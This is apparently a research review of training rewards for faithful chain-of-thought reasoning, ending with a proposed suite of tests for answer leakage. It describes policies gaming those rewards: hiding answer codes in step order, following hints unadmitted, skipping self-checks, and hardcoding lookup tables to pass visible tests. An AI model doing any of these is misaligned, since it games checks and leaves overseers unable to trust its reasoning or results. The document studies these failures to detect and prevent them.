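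Adding Mistakes had a different side effect, which was to reward the policy for not checking its work. A policy that corrects the inserted mistake keeps its original answer and loses reward. The share of chains with phrases such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%. In a number game that requires trying out calculations, the share of steps containing a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

These exploits depend on how each score disturbs the text, and they don't look like encoding. The truncation rewards would even penalise a code near the start of a chain, because most of the cuts would leave the code in place and the answer unchanged.

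The gains for CRoS are less certain than the losses for truncation. The accuracies in the table come from 500 problems. On a larger set of 2,500, CRoS scored 44.9% and the outcome reward alone scored 43.6%, each with a margin of error of about two points. SR and Adding Mistakes fell below the outcome reward, to 40.6% and 41.9%. The truncation rewards were still far behind, at 34.3% and 35.4%. With a larger version of Gemma, CRoS was ahead by three points, averaged over five difficulty levels.

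Shuffling also doesn't fully explain the gains. When the policy received the raw score $F$ instead of a rank, average accuracy across the difficulty levels was 34.5%, below the 38.0% for the outcome reward alone. With ranks at the same reward weight, it was 39.8%. CIR, however, reached only 34.1% even with the same ranking and weight as the main version of CRoS.

The improvement in acknowledging hints is more interesting, because none of the reward definitions refers to hints. The strongest baseline was the untrained model, at 20.2%. On a stricter test that required the chain to name the source of the hint, CRoS scored 26.0% and the best baseline scored 13.3%.

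But the sycophancy scores show that CRoS also made the model the easiest to mislead. If those scores are the share of questions on which the model adopted the hint, it followed a hint without admitting it on roughly 14% of questions after CRoS and 11% after training on outcomes alone. These are rough estimates from averages, but they suggest that after CRoS the model admitted a larger share of its hint-following without reducing how often it followed hints unadmitted.

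### Could the order of the steps become a code?

The model that computes $F$ is frozen, so it cannot learn a convention from the policy. REAL-X gets the same protection by training its predictor on random masks. Hsia and colleagues' second attack shows the limit of this protection, since a policy can also exploit biases that a frozen scorer already has. The order of the steps leaves plenty of room for a code, because ten steps can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, enough to encode almost 22 bits.

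Suppose a rollout for the dance-class question consists of four lines, "maybe 50%", "maybe 55%", "maybe 65%" and "maybe 60%", and then answers 60%. None of the lines gives a reason for an answer. But if the scorer tends to give a higher probability to the last candidate in the text, shuffling the lines makes 60% less likely, and $F$ is positive. The order of the lines would then encode the answer, much as the position of L2X's single pixel encoded the digit.

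Genuine arguments also depend on order, so a high $F$ doesn't show which case applies. Shuffling only the earlier lines and leaving the last in place would help, but *CRoS* reports no such control. It does insert an answer-revealing sentence at different points in a chain, and treats a stable score as a good sign. In that test, Early Answering ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, Adding Mistakes from 0.36 to 0.54 and CRoS from 0.07 to 0.12. But the scores have different scales, and relative to its lowest value, CRoS varied slightly more than Adding Mistakes.

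The chains stayed long and usually derived their answers, which gives some reason to doubt that a code developed in this experiment. A separate language model also judged that CRoS produced correct answers with correct reasoning more often than the outcome reward did (43.4% compared with 41.4%, averaged over different numbers of attempts). If the policy had relied on order as a signal, training would have done little to keep its reasoning sound. Still, a judge that checks for logical errors could miss a code in the order of valid steps.

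Because the scorer is frozen, $F$ measures how the original model responds to a shuffled chain, and the trained policy may respond differently. The results on hints are valuable partly because they come from the policy itself.

### Giving the attribution to a reward model

Developers can use an attribution without rewarding the policy for a high score. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) supplies one to a reward model, a network that rates whole responses. In the main task, Llama-3.1-8B answers algebra questions after being given a "math book" that contains the solution and told not to use it. Without the attribution, the reward model receives the question, the instruction and the response, but no information about how Llama reached its answer. It therefore gives high ratings to correct answers that don't disclose their source.

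Choosing the best of 16 responses by these ratings raised accuracy from 74.7% to 93.3% and lowered the share of responses that admitted using the solution from 2.2% to 1.2%. This exploits a reward that depends only on the text, and it makes explanations less faithful without any encoding.

Ferreira and colleagues counter this by asking the question again with an unrelated solution in the book. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the first response admitting that it used the solutions, and the reward model rates the extended response. The simple version adds the admission whenever the two answers differ, while a stricter version adds it only if the first answer is correct and the second is wrong. The strict version closed 39% of the accuracy gap to a model without the solution, and the simple one closed 9%. Ordinary variation between samples probably explains much of the difference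 between the two versions, since answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the book.

In the strict version, the admission appears only on correct responses, so it reveals that the answer is right. Ferreira and colleagues don't discuss this label leakage. It did no harm here because the reward model wasn't trained on these admissions and mostly treated them as confessions of breaking the rules. A reward model trained on such data could learn to treat them as a sign of a correct answer.

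Ferreira and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on pairs of high-rated and low-rated responses. They counted a response as unfaithful if the answer was correct only with the solution available and the chain contained no admission of using it. With the larger of two reward models and a majority vote over 16 samples, the share of unfaithful responses rose from 27.6% to 39.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 34.3% with the strict admissions. On a second task, which tests for gender stereotypes in pronoun choice, it rose from 12.7% to 26.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 15.2% with the strict admissions.

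The remedy did not help everywhere. When the model gave its single most likely response to each algebra question, the strict admissions increased the unfaithful share from 24.8% to 25.6%. The model trained on a fixed set of pairs and never had repeated chances to adapt to the check, so these results do not show whether it would learn to evade the check.

Attribution can also explain the reward instead of the policy. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a reward model's score would change if each token were replaced with an empty one, and set each token's reward accordingly. They report an 11.5% improvement over an outcome reward on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The method distributes credit for an existing score, so it doesn't reward the policy for making its reasoning look important, but it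 still passes on any faults in the reward model.

### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and alter how GRPO changes the model's weights. They want information to pass from the question to the reasoning and from there to the answer, with no direct route around the reasoning. They test four methods:

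- **CoT Gradient** lets only the reasoning tokens contribute to changes in the weights.
- **Update Mask** prevents the answer from attending to the question during the update.
- **Gradient Mask** keeps that attention but blocks the learning signal that would strengthen it.
- **FACT** disturbs the model's internal representation of the question and trains the model to cope.

One experiment adds a hint, correct 75% of the time, to arithmetic questions. Ordinary GRPO taught the model to follow the hint, usually without mentioning it. All four methods raised the mention rate, but a "mention" requires only that the hinted number appear somewhere in the reasoning, as it will in any chain that works towards that answer.

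In a more demanding check, Jia and colleagues changed the hinted number in either the question or the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary GRPO, changing the number in the question had the larger effect. After CoT Gradient, Update Mask and Gradient Mask, changing it in the reasoning affected the answer about as much or more.

In another experiment, the model had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests that it could read. With every method, it learned to write programs that looked up the expected outputs in a table. These programs passed nearly all of the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. With three of the methods, the model's reasoning often showed the lookup table, so someone reading it could catch the exploit, but this almost never happened with ordinary GRPO or Gradient Mask.

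No explanation score enters the reward in these experiments, so training does not directly reward the policy for inflating one. A hidden code in the reasoning could still be useful under Update Mask, which trains a single network both to write the reasoning and to recover the answer from it without access to the question. The visible lookup tables suggest that such a code was unnecessary on this task.

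In a side result, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The researchers then blocked attention from the answer to the reasoning and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. The reasoning appeared less necessary for Qwen3-8B. Two models are too few to reject the score, but a reward based on it would have favoured the distilled model, which acknowledged the hint less often.

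### Rewarding accurate disclosure

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward the explanation for matching the result of an experiment on the model. They insert a word into a question, such as "secretly" in a sentence about a man who stays late to finish a colleague's report, and check whether the model's decision changes. With $I=1$ if it changes and $M=1$ if the explanation mentions the word, the reward is

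$$r=\mathbf 1\{M=I\}.$$

The word made a difference in half of the examples, so a policy that always or never mentioned it would earn an average reward of only 0.5. GRPO raised the correlation between $M$ and $I$ from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For a second experiment, which inserted opinions such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, the paper reports correlations of 0.66 and 0.61. It gives the same two figures for models trained to predict whether an opinion would change their decision, so one pair may be a copying error.

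The opinions also give the model an easy shortcut, because it writes its explanation after seeing both the opinion and its own decision. If the opinions usually favour an answer the model wouldn't otherwise choose, it can earn most of the reward by mentioning the teacher whenever the opinion matches its decision. The disclosure would often be true, but the model wouldn't need to know what caused the decision. Inserted adverbs can't be matched to a decision in this way, so the lower correlations for them are more convincing.

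Cheah and colleagues looked for two kinds of gaming. The explanations did not copy more of the question, but they became shorter, especially when they left out the inserted word. Cheah and colleagues interpret this as a way to avoid false mentions. The shortening is a mild exploit of the reward, because saying less about everything can improve an explanation's chances of a high score.

The scoring also detects mentions by matching forms of the inserted word, so an explanation could deny that "secretly" had any influence and still count as disclosing it. The values of $I$ come from the model before training, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect decisions drifting towards those old values. None of their checks tests whether the wording of an explanation encodes the decision, which is already available to the model writing the explanation.

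### Rewards for looking at the right part of an image

Models that reason about images provide some of the best evidence on how a policy raises an attention score. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* introduces Self-Saliency, which rewards a model for attending to the objects it mentions. For each reasoning step that describes the image, a separate model draws boxes around those objects. The score is

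$$\phi=\frac{\text{mean attention inside the boxes}}{\text{highest attention on any patch of the image}}.$$

The attention comes from only two of the model's attention heads, which the researchers chose because their scores correlated best with correct answers.

Training with the attention reward averaged 64.3 on 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for the same training without it. Two controls scored 63.4 with a fixed rectangle in the centre of the image instead of the boxes, and 63.3 with boxes based on the question, so the small gain seems to depend on matching the boxes to the reasoning. Gong and colleagues' method, which uses boxes drawn by people, scored 63.6 when retrained on the same base model.

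They then tested how the policy had raised its score. Its reasoning had shrunk from 230 tokens to 150 and referred to larger regions of the image. To separate the effect of the text from changes in attention, they gave identical reasoning to the models from before and after training. In the two rewarded heads, the share of attention inside the boxes was 46.2% for both models. Across all heads in that layer, it rose from 61.2% to 62.1% after training. This suggests that the policy raised its score mainly by changing its text to match its existing attention.

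Whether this counts as an exploit depends on the aim. The researchers accept it as one of two ways to make text and attention agree, but it would not satisfy anyone who wanted the reward to redirect the model's attention. The score can also rise when the highest attention value falls, even if the boxes receive no more attention. Training did move attention away from the corners of the image, where it tends to peak. Neither change is encoding, since nothing in these results suggests that the attention or the choice of objects signals the answer.

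When the boxes are fixed in advance, as in the reward used by Gong and colleagues, the policy cannot choose easier targets by rewording its reasoning. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses no boxes and gives a reward of 1 if tokens whose prediction depends on the image attend to the image sufficiently more than the other tokens do. A policy could meet that condition by reducing the other tokens' attention to the image.

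None of these experiments tests whether a mask used as a reward encodes the answer, and no published experiment seems to. The reinforcement learning studies measured accuracy, length, attention and the mention of hints, and a mask could encode the answer without changing any of them.

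## Testing an explainer reward for leakage, step by step

Researchers have already built most of the tools needed to test a mask-based reward for leakage, though for other purposes. Some of the tests below come from work on selectors and some from work on written explanations. The rest are proposals based on that work, and nobody seems to have tried them on a reward for reasoning.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Origin |
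|---|---|---|---|
| Mask alone | The text disappears | Masks and answers | Published for image and text classifiers |
| Content swap | The text under the mask | Question, mask and predictor | Proposal, based on a published measure that replaces whole chains |
| Two predictors | The masks used in training | Network, rollouts and training time | Published for selectors |
| Added information | Whether the predictor can learn from the selection | The displayed text | Published for small sets of masks; the version for long chains is a proposal |
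| Wrong answer | The answer that the mask has to restore | Question, chain, model and fitting settings | Proposal |
| Restated answer | Credit for words that give the answer away | Question and answer | Published for written explanations |
| Checkpoints | The policy's weights | Questions and settings of the other tests | Length-matched baselines are published; repeating the leakage tests is a proposal |

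All the tests start from rollouts sampled from one frozen checkpoint, each with its question, chain, answer and mask. The label is the answer the model gave, even when that answer is wrong, because the tests concern the model's behaviour.

Multiple-choice questions are the most convenient because they have few possible answers. The developer should shuffle the options before sampling and keep all rollouts for a question on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise a classifier could do well by recognising the question.

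### Predict the answer from the mask alone

This step tests for leakage by training a classifier on the mask alone and measuring how often it predicts the answer on new questions. Jacovi and Goldberg did this for text highlights, and Rong and colleagues did it for image masks. A mask over a chain of thought often has graded values, so the classifier should receive those as well as a kept-or-hidden version. Jethani and colleagues warn that an explainer can encode the label in any numbers it outputs, such as the coefficients of a small linear model.

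A fairer baseline than chance is a second classifier that receives a mask from another question's rollout of about the same length. Chains that end in one answer may be longer than the others, and most masks may favour the last few lines whatever the answer is. The borrowed mask reflects both patterns but has no other link to the answer. *VAttnPO* (2026) uses attention to an image to set how strongly a reward affects training on each token. As a similar control, it compares high-attention tokens with random tokens and with tokens from matching positions.

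If the baseline is 25%, a test on 1,000 independent rollouts has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Accuracy well above the baseline shows that the mask correlates with the answer, which is a reason to continue testing but not proof of leakage. Rong and colleagues note that a mask and the visible content can't be fully independent if both depend on the class.

Baseline accuracy doesn't rule out encoding either. In the three-coin example, the selection reveals which coin determines the label, but this helps only a predictor that also receives the coin's value. Given the selection alone, the label is still 50–50, so this encoding selector would pass the test.

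### Keep the mask and swap the text

The content swap uses two rollouts for the dance-class question, one that answers 60% and one that overlooks the word "remaining" and answers 55%. The tester matches up their steps, applies the first chain's mask to the second chain's text, and asks for the answer. If the mask only marks the steps that matter, the prediction should change to 55%.

A prediction that stays at 60% has several possible causes, and two controls help separate them. The first repeats the swap without a mask. If the model still answers 60%, it is ignoring the reasoning, which is a saliency problem and not leakage. The second uses a borrowed mask that restores about as much text as the original. If the model also answers 60% with that mask, it has probably lost too much of the new chain and is answering from the question. If only the original mask brings back the old answer, leakage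 is the most likely explanation.

*CRoS* describes an earlier measure, Indirect Effect, which replaces a chain with one that supports a different answer and checks whether the model's answer changes. The new part is keeping a fitted mask in place during the replacement.

A selector can pass this test and still leak. In the coin example, changing the displayed coin from 1 to 0 reverses the prediction, as it should, even though the selection itself adds information. The swap detects a mask that overrides the text, but it can miss one that affects how the predictor uses the text.

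A stricter companion test, based on work by Oosterhuis and colleagues, keeps the displayed text fixed, changes the hidden text and runs the selector again. A leak-free selector must make the same selection with the same probability. One counterexample proves leakage as they define it, but proving that a selector is leak-free requires ruling out every counterexample.

The smallest example has two independent binary features, and the label is their sum. The selector shows the first feature if both are 1, the second if exactly one is 1, and nothing if both are 0. The pattern of shown and hidden features always reveals the label, even though the selector hides 62.5% of the values. Comparing the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) is enough to expose the leak. The first feature is 1 in both, but the selector shows it only when the second is also 1.

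A mask fitted to the answer, as in AtManRL, will rarely meet this standard, because the fitting procedure receives the label directly. For such masks, it is more useful to compare how much the mask changes when the hidden text changes with how much it changes when the developer repeats the fit without changing the text.

### Compare two predictors

The comparison that exposed L2X's one-pixel code also works on chains of thought. It uses two copies of a small language model, both trained to predict the answer from masked chains. One copy trains on the selector's masks, and the other, the evaluator, trains on random masks. Both are then tested on the selector's masks for new questions. If the first copy does much better than the evaluator, it has probably learned a code.

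A gap of a few points is weak evidence of leakage, as REAL-X's result on the digits showed. One way to reduce false alarms is to train the evaluator on the selector's own masks after moving each one to another question's chain of similar length. This exposes the evaluator to masks of realistic size and shape that contain no information about the text they cover beyond its length. This is a proposal and would need to be checked against ordinary random masks.

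AtManRL has no predictor that trains on masks, but the comparison is still worth running. A large gap would mean the masks contain a code that a later model could learn, and the content swap would help show whether the current model already responds to it. The trained copy should never supply the reward, because that would create the joint training the test is meant to detect.

The comparison should use log-probability as well as accuracy, because marginal encoding can leave accuracy unchanged. Even then, a selector can pass while exploiting the evaluator's errors, as Hsia and colleagues' highlights did, or leaving out contrary evidence. Developers could use the evaluator to choose the best version of a jointly trained explainer, but Jethani and colleagues warn that if the objective itself favours encoding the label in the mask, this helps only while training optimises the objective poorly.

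### An invented example with four options

This example is invented. A model answers questions with options A to D and gives each answer equally often. Its chain has four steps, one per option, and each step ends in a verdict such as "C fits" or "D fails". In 60% of chains the steps are in alphabetical order, and in the rest the order is random. A selector keeps one step from each chain.

The honest selector keeps the step with the option that fits. The encoding selector ignores the verdicts and keeps step 2 if the answer is A, step 3 if it is B, step 4 if it is C and step 1 if it is D. This code is about the simplest possible because it uses one position per answer. Ellinson and colleagues compare it to a one-hot vector (a list with a single 1). Suppose each predictor learns the most reliable cue in its training data and guesses when several answers are equally likely.

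| Result | Honest selector | Encoding selector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from the mask alone (baseline 25%) | 70% | 100% |
| Predictions that follow swapped text | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the predictor trained on the selector's masks | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the evaluator trained on random masks | 100% | 40% |

The honest selector's mask predicts the answer far better than the baseline. When the model takes the options in alphabetical order, the position of the fitting step reveals the answer. In the other chains, predictions from position are right a quarter of the time, which brings overall accuracy to 70%. The mask is sound despite this correlation, because anyone who reads "C fits" already knows the answer and learns nothing more from its position.

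The content swap distinguishes the two selectors. When "A fits" replaces the kept step, the honest selector's predictor changes its answer to A, because verdicts were its most reliable cue. The encoding selector's predictor learned to rely on position, so it keeps its old answer.

The evaluator's results support the same conclusion. The encoding selector happens to keep the fitting step in 10% of chains. In the other 90%, it keeps a step like "D fails", which leaves the evaluator to guess among three options. The evaluator is therefore right 40% of the time overall, compared with 50% when steps are chosen at random, so the encoding selector's choices are worse evidence than random ones.

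If every chain were alphabetical, the honest mask would also predict the answer 100% of the time. Its predictor could then learn either the position or the verdict, so an honest selector might fail the content swap. The evaluator would still give different results for the two selectors (100% and 33%). A developer should make sure that the order of the steps varies before relying on the swap.

### Estimate what the selection adds

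The difference between the same two predictors' average log-probabilities also measures how much information the selection adds once the text is known. For the encoding selector, the average is 0 for the trained predictor and $0.9\ln\tfrac13\approx-0.99$ for the evaluator, so the selection adds 0.99 of the 1.39 nats needed to identify one of four answers. For the honest selector, the selection adds nothing.

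The published alternative, Puli and colleagues' information term, is feasible for masks over four steps but not for masks over hundreds of tokens, because almost every mask that long is unique.

A proposed, cruder version reduces the mask to a few summaries, such as the step with the highest average value, the number of restored tokens and whether the last line was restored. It then compares a predictor trained on the restored text, with the gaps closed, to one trained on the same text plus the summaries. If the summaries improve predictions on new questions, the selection may be adding information.

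Some of any improvement may be legitimate, because a line like "this one fits" means little without its position. Repeating the comparison with borrowed masks shows how much positions contribute on their own. If there is no improvement, the summaries are harmless, but a finer pattern in the mask could still encode the label.

### Fit the mask to a wrong answer

None of these comparisons is designed to detect a mask that supports its answer by suppressing the evidence against it. One can test for this by fitting a new mask to each answer the model did not give, while keeping the question, chain, weights and fitting settings the same. If the reward barely changes, it does not measure how well the reasoning supports the answer.

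For example, suppose the fit to the model's own answer gets a reward of 0.30 and the fits to the three other options get 0.28, 0.29 and 0.31. If rewards for different rollouts on the same question typically differ by 0.05, the choice of answer affects the reward less than other differences between the rollouts do. GRPO would then reinforce those other differences.

The developer also has to check whether each fit succeeded. A mask can produce a number even if it fails to make the wrong answer probable, but that number means little. Failed fits are a good sign because they suggest that the mask cannot steer the model to an arbitrary target. To make a fair comparison, the developer uses only fits that reach a similar probability and reports separately how many fell short.

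A wrong answer can also have real support. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) describes an explainer that makes a separate mask for each class in a photograph. In one photograph without a bottle, it marked a large area for "bottle". This was consistent with the classifier, which gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%. The equivalent check here is to record the probability the model gives each option before any masking, and to separate options that the chain discusses from those it never mentions.

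No published study seems to have run this test on a reward. The closest work is Liu and colleagues' attacker, which tests and trains a predictor. With AtManRL's settings, a four-option question needs three extra fits per rollout, or 600 optimisation steps in total, so testing a few hundred rollouts is more realistic than testing the whole training set.

Rewarding the difference between the fit to the model's answer and the fits to the other answers would favour support specific to that answer, but it could also penalise a chain that includes serious reasoning for an alternative before rejecting it. The difference may also be large simply because the chain states the answer, as in "so the answer is 60%".

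### Control for restated answers

The direct check is to remove the closing statement, refit the mask and see whether the rollouts for a question keep their ranking. A second check is to add a closing statement to chains that lack one. If either edit changes the ranking, the reward depends heavily on whether the chain states its answer.

Deleting a sentence works only when the answer is in a sentence of its own. Researchers who evaluate written explanations have developed statistical controls for less obvious cases. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, ask how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer. The observer, called the simulator, is another language model. It learns from the question and explanation together, with one or the other missing at random, so that it can also predict from either alone. The score, LAS, then takes four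 steps:

1. Predict each answer from the explanation alone. If the prediction is right, count the explanation as leaking.
2. Predict the answer from the question alone, and again from the question and explanation.
3. Within the leaking group, and separately within the non-leaking group, calculate how much the explanation raises accuracy.
4. Average the two gains, giving each group equal weight.

$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\big(\Delta_{\text{leaking}}+\Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\big)$$

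Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while the other 100 lower it by 6. The plain average is a gain of 8.4 points, but LAS is only 2 because it weights the two groups equally. This keeps the larger group from dominating, which matters because even good explanations usually leak. Hase and colleagues, who don't consider an explanation bad because it leaks, estimate that about 85% of human explanations leak in a set of common-sense questions and about 97% in a set on whether one sentence follows from another.

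Adjusting for leakage can reverse a ranking. On the common-sense questions, one model wrote its explanations after choosing its answers, and the simulator predicted 92.3% of those answers. With human explanations, it predicted 90.1%. But LAS was −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones.

The leakage label is only approximate. When three of the researchers did the simulator's task on 600 examples, they could guess the answer from the explanation alone in 87 cases where the simulator could not, and the reverse happened in 45. Ordinary quality ratings can't replace the label, because the best predictor of how highly crowd workers rated an explanation was whether it gave the answer away.

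Hase and colleagues also used the idea as a training signal. Their reward rose when the simulator could predict the answer from the question and explanation, and fell when the explanation alone was enough. With an approximate gradient, the share of leaking explanations from the same model fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. Its LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1, though that rise is within the margin of error. With reinforcement learning, training was unstable and LAS fell to −9.2. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that, because the simulator trained alongside the model, the two could have drifted towards using words with meanings of their own.

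LAS breaks down when every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty. That is a serious problem for chains of thought, which so often end with the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, avoid the grouping and try to make the evaluator ignore the words that leak:

1. Train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most across the dataset. Such a model is too weak to follow an argument, so these words are probably shortcuts.
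2. Have another model rewrite only those words, once for each possible answer, while the correct label stays the same.
3. Train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty unless the same predictor is optimal for each version. The rewritten words are no longer a consistent guide to the label, so the evaluator learns to disregard them.
4. Score the original explanation by how much it raises this evaluator's log-probability for the right answer, compared with a model that receives only the question.

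*RORA* tests its metric on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. For that question, the useful explanation lists facts about people and horses. The others add the answer to those facts, restate the question and answer as a statement, or give only the answer. The comparison includes Rationale Quality, which resembles LAS but doesn't control for leakage, and the score from *REV* (2022), which measures what an explanation adds to a bare restatement of the question and answer. The metrics use different scales, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

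| Score | Facts | Facts and answer | Restated question and answer | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Rationale Quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only RORA gives the facts about the same score with and without the answer and puts both well above the empty explanations. On individual explanations, its correlation with human judgements was 0.36, which is modest but better than REV's 0.05. Setting RORA's threshold for suspicious words too high lets restatements score well, and setting its penalty too strong pushes every score towards zero.

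To test an explainer reward, a developer could calculate RORA for the chains that earn the most and the least reward on each question. If the high-reward chains are no more informative by this measure, the reward depends on something else. RORA's first step might also detect a private code. For example, if the small model can predict option B from the phrase "let me check", the policy may be using that phrase as a signal. Simple word-based models would probably miss a code based on the order of the steps.

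Both scores measure whether text informs an outside reader, and a chain can do that even if the model did not use it. RORA may also discount a figure such as "60%" when it is the genuine result of a calculation.

### Repeat the tests during training

Every test should run once before training and again at regular checkpoints, with the same questions and fitting settings. Some correlation between mask and answer is normal, so an increase from the starting value is more suspicious than a high value.

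The text changes during training, so each checkpoint needs a new evaluator, but the original one, trained on the starting chains, remains useful for comparison. If the new evaluator recovers the answers from the latest chains much better than the original does, the policy may have developed a convention that the original never learned, or it may only have changed its style. People should read some of these chains. *CRoS* reports that models trained on older causality rewards sometimes made incorrect calculations without acknowledging a hint, which a reader could notice but a score might not reveal.

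Shorter chains can change several of the results even without leakage. Höth and colleagues compare AtManRL with models trained under length penalties, and those models could also serve as baselines for the leakage tests. If mask-only accuracy rises just as much in a length-penalized model with chains of the same length, the saliency reward is probably not responsible for the increase.

Some measures should stay out of the reward and disturb the model in a different way than the reward does. For a reward based on attention masks, planted hints are a good choice. So is the check by Jia and colleagues, which changes a number in either the question or the reasoning and can reveal whether the model gets its answer directly from the question. A second attention score would probably share the reward's weaknesses.

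Stable results at every checkpoint make a growing code less likely, but only for the questions tested and the kinds of code the tests can detect. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best leakage results also selects for policies that pass those tests, so it makes sense to save one test for the final model.

### From results to causes

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What to change |
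|---|---|---|
| The mask alone predicts the answer, but predictions follow swapped text and the two predictors agree | Evidence for different answers sits in different places | Nothing in the reward; vary the order of options and steps to get a clearer test |
| The mask alone predicts the answer, predictions ignore swapped text and the evaluator does much worse | A code in the positions | Stop training the predictor on the selector's masks; use random masks or a frozen model |
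| The mask alone predicts nothing, but the selection adds information once the text is known | The selector hides a step that determines how to read the others | Let the selector keep more steps, or make it choose each step using only those already shown |
| The model ignores swapped text even without a mask | It answers from the question | Use harder questions, and leave out those it can answer without reasoning |
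| Masks fitted to wrong answers succeed and earn almost the same reward | The mask steers the model | Narrow the range of mask values and repeat the test |
| Removing the closing statement reorders the rollouts | The reward depends on whether the chain restates its answer | Fit the mask only to the text before the answer first appears |
| New predictors understand recent chains much better than old ones do, and outside measures do not improve | A private convention in the policy's text | Return to an earlier checkpoint, and require a frozen copy of the original model to recover the answer too |
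| The improvement disappears against a model with equally short chains | Brevity | Correct the reward for length, or use the simpler length penalty |
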